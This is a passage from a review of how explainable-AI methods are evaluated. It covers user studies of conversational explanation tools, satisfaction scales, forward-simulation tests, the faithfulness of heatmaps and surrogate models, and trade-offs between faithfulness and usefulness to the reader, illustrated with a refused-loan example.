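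Using all four objectives against a coloured square that matched the answer 95% of the time made ResNet18 more robust and more reliant on the clothing. Its heatmaps also became more plausible, but, surprisingly, fidelity fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps' emphasis on the clothing had increased more than the network's reliance on it. Before the correction, heatmaps could score well on fidelity just by highlighting the square, because the network relied on it.

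None of the four results could therefore be inferred from another. This also weakens the argument that a plausible explanation is a sign of a better model, at least when training has targeted the explanation. A loan officer who has had the postcode removed from the model's reasons would do better to check the correction by changing the applicant's postcode and running the model again to see whether the decision changes than by relying on a new explanation. Even an unchanged decision would not rule out an indirect influence, because a model can often infer a forbidden feature from others that are correlated with it.

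The study is a favourable test of these methods in some ways. Every training picture came with an exact outline of the right evidence, whereas a real user might correct only a few dozen explanations and mark some of them badly. The planted clues were also simpler than most real ones. No users took part, so the study tested learning from corrections but not whether people know which corrections to make.

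### Whether control improves understanding

People generally like being able to question or adjust an explanation, but showing that this improves their understanding of the model is harder.

The strongest evidence comes from Slack and colleagues' own test of TalkToModel. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with at least graduate-level knowledge of it. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a point-and-click dashboard. Participants could also say they were unable to find the answer.

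| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: accuracy on those questions | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: accuracy on those questions | 62.5% | 100% |

The health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions count as wrong. They and the machine learning group were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question instead of 159.

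This benefit is large, but it is mostly in finding information, and finding an attribution quickly does not help someone tell whether it is faithful. One question, for instance, asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Nearly half the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the patient and put the features in order. TalkToModel did these steps for them.

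The machine learning group made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, but only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One participant in this group preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without help.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel and tested the new version with 30 people, who completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. Both versions used the same explanation tools, so the improvement came from making those tools easier to question.

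Results from smaller studies are less consistent. In *Explainability Assistant* (2026), three energy experts all preferred a conversational system to a dashboard, and got 100% of their tasks right with it, compared with 93% with the dashboard. Barbu and colleagues tested a version of the same system on a model that predicts heart disease, with five participants from healthcare backgrounds. Both interfaces gave access to the same model and explanation methods, and the participants had no clear favourite. They found the conversation easier to start and its answers more clearly about one patient. But the dashboard let them see the model's overall behaviour alongside a single prediction, and kept the model visibly separate from the chatbot. That separation is useful because a fluent chatbot can easily seem to be describing its own reasoning. All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that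 combined the two interfaces.

A dashboard may also be too weak a comparison. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), an early report on an unfinished experiment, leaves open whether conversation improves performance when a well-designed alternative exists, and warns that users may overestimate how much they understand. The full experiment will compare conversation with prepared questions and answers, and with no help. If the prepared answers work as well as conversation, the benefit comes from the information and not from the user's control over it.

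The same doubt applies to the user tests of MUSE. Participants who saw standard explanations answered 94.5% of questions correctly in an average of 160 seconds. Another 11 participants saw explanations customized to each question and answered 98.3% correctly in 78 seconds. But Lakkaraju and colleagues had chosen the features for them, so the participants received more relevant explanations without controlling anything. The researchers also marked the answers against the rules in the explanation, not against the neural network it described. If those rules had agreed with the network on 80% of patients, a participant who read them perfectly would still have been wrong about the network for the other 20%.

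Control can also please people without helping them. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, giving input made the AI seem more useful to participants but did not significantly improve accuracy.

Letting people ask their own questions may still protect them from a misleading explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani let a few of their law students explore the bail classifier with the original MUSE, which could show how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Most of these students distrusted the classifier, as did most people who saw its actual rules. However, the students already suspected that race might matter, and their tool let them ask about it. A developer who removes race from one explanation could also remove it from the answers to every question.

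## What tests with people measure

Human-grounded evaluation is a method of judging explanations by testing them with people. Researchers can use it to assess faithfulness as well as user-facing properties, such as agreement with prior knowledge. They can also assess both kinds of property computationally.

| | Scored by computation | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with prior knowledge | Overlap between a heatmap and the box someone drew around the husky | Raters say whether the explanation matches how they would explain the label |
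| Faithfulness | Fall in the model's confidence when the highest-scoring pixels are deleted | People use the explanation to predict the model's output |

*Unifying VXAI* comes close to making this assumption when it recommends distinguishing human-grounded evaluation of comprehensibility from computed evaluation of faithfulness. However, it also lists plausibility among the qualities that computers can score.

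A computed measure of agreement with prior knowledge is easily mistaken for a measure of faithfulness. Some researchers have used people's labels for individual words to argue that attribution scores were right about the model. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises this argument as faulty.

Having people predict a model's output from an explanation tests the explanation's faithfulness and readability together. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that this is a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as a judge. If people succeed and had no other way to work out the output, the explanation must have told them something true about the model. If they fail, the explanation may be false, or it may be faithful but too hard to use, as a bank's complete scoring formula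 might be.

### Rating scales

The easiest way to test an explanation with people is to ask what they think of it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system. In the version that *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces, users rate their agreement with eight statements. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger and colleagues (2020) proposed the System Causability Scale, which has ten statements and is based on an older usability questionnaire.

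| Property | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | System Causability Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the user | The explanations are useful for the intended goals and show how to use the model | I understood the explanations in the context of my work |
| Agreement with prior knowledge | No statement | I could use the explanations with what I know, and the data included all the relevant known causes |
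| Controllability | No statement | I could change the level of detail |
| Faithfulness | No statement | No statement |

One statement on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale mentions accuracy, but it is about whether the explanations show how accurate the model is. A statement about whether the explanations are accurate would not help much, because users usually have nothing to check the explanations against.

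The scales cover the user-facing properties only lightly. The draft Explanation Satisfaction Scale had a ninth statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many of the 35 practitioners who reviewed the draft found it confusing. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation, so the final scale does not directly penalize explanations for including irrelevant details.

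The System Causability Scale has one statement about control. When experts reviewed an Italian translation, this was one of three statements that scored slightly too low and needed rewording, according to *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025). They removed another statement, which said that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) warns that the original scale was designed to be brief rather than as valid as possible.

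Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether good explanations score higher than bad ones on their scale. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and directions on mobile phones. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But the bad explanations were short and contained irrelevant details as well as false statements, so the volunteers could have rated them low without noticing the falsehoods. The result therefore does not show that a detailed, fluent and false explanation would get a low score.

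Ratings of different qualities may measure the same thing, so a study that reports high satisfaction and high understandability may not have two separate findings. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) analysed 166 people's ratings of explanations and estimated a correlation of about 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability. This looks like a halo effect, in which a person's general impression determines their answer to every question.

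Ratings can show whether people found an explanation clear or would want to use it again. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review that found satisfaction to be a more useful measure with experts than with lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of the explanation.

### Predicting people's ratings

Ratings are expensive to collect at scale, so some researchers have trained computers to predict them. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, did this for image classifiers in a project called PASTA. They applied 20 explanation methods to classifiers' labels for 1,000 pictures. Most of the methods produced heatmaps, and the others listed concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Twenty-four trained annotators in India answered six questions about the explanations on a five-point scale. Five annotators rated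 each of the 21,100 explanations, which gave 633,000 ratings.

The first question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the label, which measures agreement with prior knowledge. The second was whether the explanation could be trusted. The average ratings were almost identical (2.83 and 2.82), so the annotators may have judged whether to trust an explanation mainly by how closely it resembled their own.

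Kazmierczak and colleagues describe these two ratings as measures of faithfulness to the model, but elsewhere they say that people cannot judge faithfulness. Their data fit the second view better. For heatmaps, the correlations between answers to the first question and several computed faithfulness scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.11.

PASTA uses a vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, to turn each explanation into a list of numbers. A small neural network then predicts the rating from these numbers and the classifier's label. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the predictions on pictures and explanation methods that were not in the training data. They measured how well the predictions agreed with the annotators' most common rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

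| Question | Best version of PASTA | A single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent with how I would explain the label? | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.24 | 0.73 |

The figures for annotators are probably somewhat too high, because each annotator's rating helped to determine the most common rating, but the gap is wide. PASTA might be good enough to compare methods over many pictures, but its score for a single explanation is a poor substitute for a person's rating.

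Researchers can also use the predicted rating to change explanations, which is riskier. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture in many copies and gives more weight to copies that the classifier still labels with high probability. They replaced this weight with

*weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's probability*

When *λ* is 0, this is the original method. Adding some of the predicted rating made the heatmaps slightly more precise. When *λ* is 1, the classifier's probability drops out of the formula, and the heatmap depends on the classifier only through its predicted label. These heatmaps highlighted spurious areas and left out others, and Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such explanations may be useless. Even a perfect predictor of ratings would not solve this problem, because people may prefer an unfaithful heatmap.

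Choosing among existing heatmaps seems less likely to reduce faithfulness than changing them. When Kazmierczak and colleagues picked the heatmap with the highest predicted rating for each picture, the average faithfulness score was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They conclude that PASTA can make explanations easier to interpret without compromising faithfulness. However, both scores are close to zero, so the heatmaps had little faithfulness to begin with.

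### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output. This measures what they can do with an explanation rather than how they feel about it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as a related test in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" for a task in which people must change the input themselves to get a different output.

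When the explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model that explains the AI model, the researcher must also decide what counts as a correct prediction. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes between predictions that match the AI model and predictions that match the surrogate. Only a match with the AI model provides evidence about faithfulness. The user tests of MUSE were closer to measuring matches with the surrogate, because researchers marked the answers against the explanation's own rules.

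People may also correctly predict a model's outputs without learning anything from the explanation. If the explanation is visible during the test, it may reveal the answer, for example through a heatmap whose colour depends on the label. People can also use their prior knowledge. If a classifier is right about 90% of animal pictures, someone who ignores the explanation and correctly names every animal will predict 90% of its outputs.

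Prior knowledge can even hide the difference between a true explanation and a false one. Suppose two groups have to predict the husky classifier's output. One group sees a false explanation that highlights the animal, so it predicts by naming the animal. The other sees a true explanation and looks for snow.

| Test pictures in which the animal and background conflict | Group with the false explanation | Group with the true explanation |
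|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 of 100 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 100% |

The false explanation looks harmless if the test contains only wolves in snow and huskies without it. A good forward simulation test therefore needs cases where the model does something people would not expect.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, took several of these precautions. Their 1,150 online participants first studied pictures with a classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new pictures without heatmaps. A baseline group never saw heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps of whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the classifier. Colin and colleagues measured the usefulness of an explanation method as

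*utility = accuracy of people who studied its heatmaps / accuracy of people who studied none*

With a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background, people who had studied Grad-CAM's heatmaps averaged about 82% accuracy, compared with 62% for the baseline group. This gives a utility of 1.34.

| Task | Utility of six explanation methods | Utility of the control heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
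| Leaves that lay people cannot easily classify | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| General pictures, half of them misclassified | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

The heatmaps were most helpful when they revealed a simple clue that people could recognise, such as the background. They did not help people predict mistakes on general pictures, perhaps because a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there.

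None of the computed faithfulness scores seemed to predict which methods would be useful. Colin and colleagues got better predictions from how complex a heatmap was and how hard it was to tell which feature it marked. But the methods differed in appearance as well as faithfulness, so a faithful heatmap could have done badly because it was harder to read. The result therefore does not show that faithfulness is unimportant.

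Some researchers replace the participants with another model. Sun trains a second model to predict the outputs of the model being explained, and measures how much more accurate it becomes when it also receives the explanations. This is cheaper and can process far more cases, but prior knowledge is also a problem here. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that language models used as the second model can bypass the explanation.

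### Heatmaps with known errors

To find out whether faithfulness itself affects understanding, researchers need to vary it while keeping everything else about the explanation the same. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 online participants and a task in which prior knowledge did not help.

In a study by Baer and colleagues, participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers made each curve from 200 random steps, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The added peak or valley covered 30 of the 200 points and could be anywhere on the curve. The random steps produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap on the curve showed which part the classification was based on.

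Baer and colleagues did not use a real AI model. The classification followed directly from the feature they had added, so they knew what a correct explanation would be. They made the heatmaps less correct by moving the highlighted region sideways. In the 70% condition, for example, 70% of the region covered the feature and 30% covered an irrelevant stretch beside it. They added noise to all the heatmaps to make them look realistic. Apart from the position of the highlighted region, the heatmaps looked alike in every condition.

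Each person saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmap showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the answer. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule afterwards |
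|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more (two extra mistakes in 20). Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. From 70% to 55%, they detected no further fall and could rule out one of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

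However, the flat stretch at the bottom is weak evidence for a threshold. People in the 70% condition were only 4.4 points above chance, so a further fall of 10 points would have taken them well below it. The results fit a steady decline that levels off at chance about as well as they fit a threshold.

The comparison for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues point out that differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods, so a clear answer would be most useful in this part of the range.

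Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions (80%) right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with a correct heatmap, people still had to discover what to look for in the highlighted part.

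Only 12 of the 23 successful participants with fully correct heatmaps could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the overall trend, the amount of variation and the position of the highlighted area. The 11 who could not name the rule may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, which is hard to do for an abstract curve. They may also have learned how to use the heatmap without understanding the AI's rule. An auditor who makes accurate predictions may therefore still be unable to state correctly in writing what a model relies on.

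Conversely, nine of the 17 people who named the right rule in the 85% condition scored below 80%. Some may have known what to look for but been misled about where to find it, though a brief mention of "peaks" was enough to count as naming the rule.

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Baer and colleagues regard as not yet properly validated. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. In the last two groups, hardly anyone made predictions good enough to justify claiming this understanding.

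The ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other conditions, most correlations were close to zero. One possible reason is that people who had found the rule knew they had, because the feedback during practice confirmed it, while those who had not found it had little to base a rating on. Consistent with this, the correlations in the fully correct condition came mainly from people who predicted well. Another possible reason is that accuracy varied less in the conditions with less correct heatmaps, which would weaken the correlations. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since accuracy still varied considerably in the 85% condition.

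Baer and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and do not settle on a cause. With about 50 people in each group, a correlation of 0.28 is barely distinguishable from zero, so the difference between the conditions may be smaller than it appears. Even so, a researcher who does not know whether an explanation is correct cannot tell whether the ratings people give it are meaningful.

The experiment gives better evidence than the earlier image studies that faithfulness can affect understanding, because it changed only the position of the highlight. It had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or drew people's attention away from the right place. The simulated AI also followed the correct rule for the task and never made a mistake, so a faithful explanation was also true about the task, unlike one showing that the husky classifier relied on snow.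 Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people recognise a bad rule when a faithful explanation shows it.

### Decisions made with the model's help

The most practical test is whether people make better decisions when they see an explanation. This test measures the explanation's benefit directly, but that benefit may have little to do with faithfulness.

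Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures from the training data. One type of heatmap came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. The researchers had subtly altered some of the pictures to make the classifier fail.

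| Additional information | Accuracy on general pictures | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did about as well with the heatmap made without using the classifier as with the Grad-CAM heatmap. A heatmap of the main object may help people look at the right part of the picture, but it cannot show them why the classifier produced its label.

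Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. On unaltered general pictures, people with heatmaps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a system that accepted or rejected labels based only on the classifier's confidence. People who checked the labels without heatmaps achieved about half of this gain. On dog breeds, which most people know less about, the automatic system did better than people with or without heatmaps. In another experiment that Baer and colleagues describe, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. People who know the subject can correct for a bad explanation, so the explanation may look harmless in a study of experts.

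Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that three automatic scores for heatmaps, including IoU and the pointing game, correlated poorly with the accuracy of people's decisions. Baer and colleagues list the paper among studies of whether correctness is related to human performance. But all three scores measure a heatmap's overlap with boxes that people drew around the object, so they measure agreement with prior knowledge. The result is better evidence against using overlap to predict usefulness than against using faithfulness.

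*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness scores with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they represent a missing feature. Participants reviewed cases such as loan applications and payments, and decided whether each was a risk. The screen layout was the same for every version, and some cases came without an explanation. The study recorded 3,735 reviews.

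No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The largest effect was a 58% increase in the odds of reporting higher confidence, compared with no explanation. The computed scores also did not predict which explanations people would find clear. One version, which replaces missing features with zero, did best on a deletion test but was the most likely to be rated confusing. Its good deletion score may be partly an artefact, since such tests can favour methods that represent missing features the same way the test does, a problem Colin and colleagues also mention. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

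Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the extra confidence poses a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The warning is reasonable, but their estimates for accuracy were imprecise. With the version people found clearest, the odds of a correct decision were 19% higher than with no explanation, but the standard error was about 23 percentage points, so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy also doesn't prove over-reliance. To show over-reliance, researchers would have to compare how often analysts followed the model's wrong scores with and without an explanation.

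## When serving the user costs faithfulness

In the study with fraud analysts, the version of Shapley values that did best on a deletion test was also the one participants were most likely to find confusing. People often take results like this to show a trade-off between serving the reader and being faithful to the model. "Trade-off" can mean several things here, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

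The weakest claim is that how well an explanation serves its reader does not determine how faithful it is. The two are then independent, and an explanation can still do both well. A stronger claim is that they sometimes conflict, so that the explanation that suits the reader best is not the most faithful one available. The strongest is that they must conflict, so that every gain for the reader reduces faithfulness. A single counterexample refutes this. If a classifier recognises huskies by their muzzles, a faithful heatmap highlights the muzzle, which is also what people expect to see.

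To find out whether there is a conflict in a particular case, we can treat the selection of an explanation as a choice with a minimum. Let *U(e)* be the score that explanation *e* gets for serving the user, *F(e)* its score on a chosen test of faithfulness, and *m* the lowest acceptable faithfulness. The task is then to

*choose the explanation e with the highest U(e), subject to F(e) ≥ m*

If several explanations are equally faithful, readers can have the one they prefer without losing any faithfulness. If the one they prefer is less faithful than another but still above the minimum, they lose some faithfulness, but no more than whoever set the minimum was willing to accept. If it falls below the minimum, readers get either an explanation they like less or one that is not faithful enough.

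### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and an attribution method accurately scores the applicant's postcode at −0.40, income at −0.25, debt at −0.20, age at −0.10 and years in the current job at +0.05. Negative scores count towards refusal. The absolute values add up to 1.00, so each one is also that feature's share of the total weight.

The bank's letter has room for two reasons. The applicant would like to hear about things they can change, here income and debt. We can roughly measure faithfulness by the listed reasons' share of the total weight.

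| Reasons listed | Reasons the applicant can change | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode, income | 1 | 0.65 |
| Postcode, debt | 1 | 0.60 |
| Income, debt | 2 | 0.45 |
| Postcode, income, debt | 2 | 0.85 |

If the minimum faithfulness is 0.40, the bank can list income and debt, the two reasons useful to the applicant, though this pair is 0.20 less faithful than the most faithful pair. If the minimum is 0.60, the bank can't pair income with debt. A letter with room for three reasons does at least as well as any pair on both measures, so the conflict comes from the length of the letter, not from the applicant's wish for useful advice.

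The share of weight depends only on which reasons the bank lists, and the heading above them matters just as much.

| Heading | Reasons given | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| What you can change | Income, debt | Answers a different question |
| Why you were refused | Income, debt | Misleads by omission |
| Why you were refused | Income (−0.65), debt (−0.20) | False |

The heading "What you can change" avoids implying that the listed factors were the main reasons for the refusal, but it does imply that changing them would help, which the attributions don't establish. If the contributions are additive, they total −0.90, and removing those of income and debt would leave −0.45, which might not be enough for approval. The bank should run the model on the improved application before giving the advice.

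Under the heading "Why you were refused", the same two reasons are each true, but the applicant will assume they were the main ones and so have no reason to ask about the postcode, which could be their best ground for a complaint.

The last letter moves the postcode's weight to income. The letter therefore appears to account for 0.85 of the total weight, although income and debt together really carry 0.45. Anyone who thinks that loans should depend on income would also find this letter the most sensible of the three.

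Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, draw a similar line in their design principles for systems that explain recommendations to practitioners. They hold that leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. Giving reasons the model does not support is, in their view, misrepresentation and never acceptable. They also require that factors presented as decisive really were decisive, which rules out the second letter even though each reason in it is true.

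They let domain experts and the organisation using the system decide which factors an explanation must always include. That is a weak safeguard in this example, because the bank may have the most to lose from mentioning postcodes.

Meske and colleagues also interviewed and observed six nursing staff, none of whom said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works. The researchers conclude that explanations for such users should not aim for fidelity to the algorithm. But people with no interest in a model's calculations may still object to being given a false reason.

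### What a short explanation costs

LIME has a trade-off of this kind built into it. Ribeiro and colleagues define its explanation of an output as the simple model *g* that minimises

*L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)*

*L* measures how unfaithful *g* is to the explained model *f* near the input, *π* gives more weight to altered copies that are closer to the original, and *Ω* penalizes complexity, such as the number of features with a non-zero weight. When *g* is a weighted sum, *L* adds up the squared differences between the outputs of *g* and *f* on the altered copies, each multiplied by that copy's weight from *π*.

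Suppose the best explanations with two, five and ten words have infidelities of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06, and the explanation with the lowest total of infidelity and length penalty is chosen. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, the totals are 0.22, 0.13 and 0.16, so the five-word explanation is chosen. With a penalty of 0.05 per word, they are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.56, so the two-word explanation is chosen even though it is much less faithful. This formula sets no minimum for faithfulness, so a large enough penalty can lead to a shorter explanation being chosen despite almost any loss of faithfulness.

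In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero up to a fixed number of words and to infinity beyond it. LIME then searches for the most faithful explanation within that limit. This is the reverse of requiring a minimum level of faithfulness, since it guarantees brevity but not faithfulness. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest estimating the explanation's faithfulness and showing the estimate to the user.

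Limiting an explanation's length can never improve the best achievable fit, but it does not always make it worse. If the model's output depends on only three words near this input, a limit of five does not reduce the fit. Explanations can also be unfaithful for reasons other than brevity. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of image patches could explain this, however long it was, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

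### Faithful on average but wrong for similar cases

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use "relevance error", a technical term unrelated to relevance to the user, to measure how much faithfulness is lost when an explanation is shortened. In their example, a model approves a loan, and an explanation needs six conditions to guarantee that the model will approve anyone who meets them. A shorter explanation lists only an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of no more than 30% of income. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. The shorter explanation is much simpler for the reader but carries a small, known risk of error.

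Finding the short explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks in general. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise fidelity error, the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's over all nearby cases, with more distant cases counting for less. The two errors can differ greatly. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on 90 of 100 similar applications, and 20 of the 100 match the applicant's on the features listed in the explanation. If eight of the ten disagreements fall among those 20, the surrogate is wrong about the model's output for 40% of the applications to which a reader would naturally apply the explanation.

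Some limit on this is possible if the explanation is anchored, meaning that it exactly reproduces the model's output for the case being explained. It then gives the same answer for every matching case, and its mistakes among those cases cannot outnumber its mistakes overall. In the example, this caps the relevance error at 10 out of 20, or 50%. Koriche and colleagues prove the general version:

*relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error*

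where *k* is the number of features in the explanation and *σ* controls how closely the nearby cases cluster around the original. With five features and *σ* = 1, relevance error can be at most about 4.8 times fidelity error. The guarantee does not work in reverse, because an explanation can be right about all the matching cases and wrong about most of the others.

LIME does not require anchoring. Koriche and colleagues compared it with two anchored methods on 16 datasets, explaining ten neural network outputs per dataset. The table shows some of the results for explanations with five non-zero weights. The anchored figures are for the method that searches for an exact solution.

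| Dataset | Fidelity error: LIME | Fidelity error: anchored | Relevance error: LIME | Relevance error: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Reoffending | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Heart disease | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.124 | 0.070 |
| House prices | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

LIME was about as faithful as the anchored method on average, and sometimes more faithful. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. It did not reproduce the model's output exactly in any of the 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than 1 on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1, which normally means the explanation gave the wrong class.

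The results varied widely among the ten cases from each dataset, so the gap for any one dataset is uncertain, but the consistency across datasets is more convincing. The conflict is between two tests of faithfulness, one of which is closer to how a reader would use the explanation. The experiment did not involve anyone's preferences. A bank that set a minimum average fidelity for explanations could approve ones that mislead applicants about cases like their own.

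The experiment also shows that shorter explanations had higher relevance error. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the maximum length, the anchored methods' error fell steadily as the limit rose from one feature to eight.

### A measured trade-off in written explanations

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) report a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility in written explanations. They studied classifiers that process a picture and text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. To explain a classifier's answers, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to turn the classifier's internal representation of an input into a sentence.

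The basic version of this explainer learned only to imitate reference explanations. People wrote these explanations for two of the three datasets. For the third, a set of memes, a language model drafted them and people checked them. The full version, CAuSE, also learned to match the classifier's answers, including those the classifier gave after the researchers swapped internal values from one input into another. An intermediate version learned to match the classifier's ordinary answers but not its answers after these swaps.

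The faithfulness test changes the internal representation in a way that alters the classifier's answer. The score combines how well the explainer's answer matches the classifier's new answer with how often the explainer still produces usable text. For plausibility, the table uses BLEU-1, which measures how many words an explanation shares with the reference.

| Dataset and classifier | Faithfulness: basic | Faithfulness: CAuSE | Plausibility: basic | Plausibility: CAuSE |
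|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes, CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 52.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Memes, Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 66.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Picture questions, VisualBERT | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Picture questions, FLAVA | 41.5 | 44.9 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Across four classifiers and three datasets, CAuSE was more faithful than the basic version in all 12 combinations. It was less plausible in 11 and equally plausible in the other. This is good evidence that faithfulness and plausibility often conflict, but not that a given gain in faithfulness always lowers plausibility by the same amount. The first row shows a large gain in faithfulness with no loss of shared words, while the last shows a small gain with a very large loss.

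The results for the intermediate version do not fit Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is inherent. With Qwen-VL, the intermediate version scored higher than the basic version on both faithfulness (65.6 against 55.4) and plausibility (0.68 against 0.58) for memes. For questions about pictures, it scored lower on both faithfulness (8.3 against 18.3) and plausibility (0.20 against 0.31). All the results come from a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

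Part of the conflict also comes from how the study measures plausibility. The reference explanations justify the correct answer, so when the classifier is wrong, an explanation that accurately reports its answer tends to share fewer words with them. In one example, the classifier wrongly labelled a meme offensive. The basic explainer wrote "not offensive because not offensive", which contradicts the classifier but overlaps more with the reference than CAuSE's explanation does.

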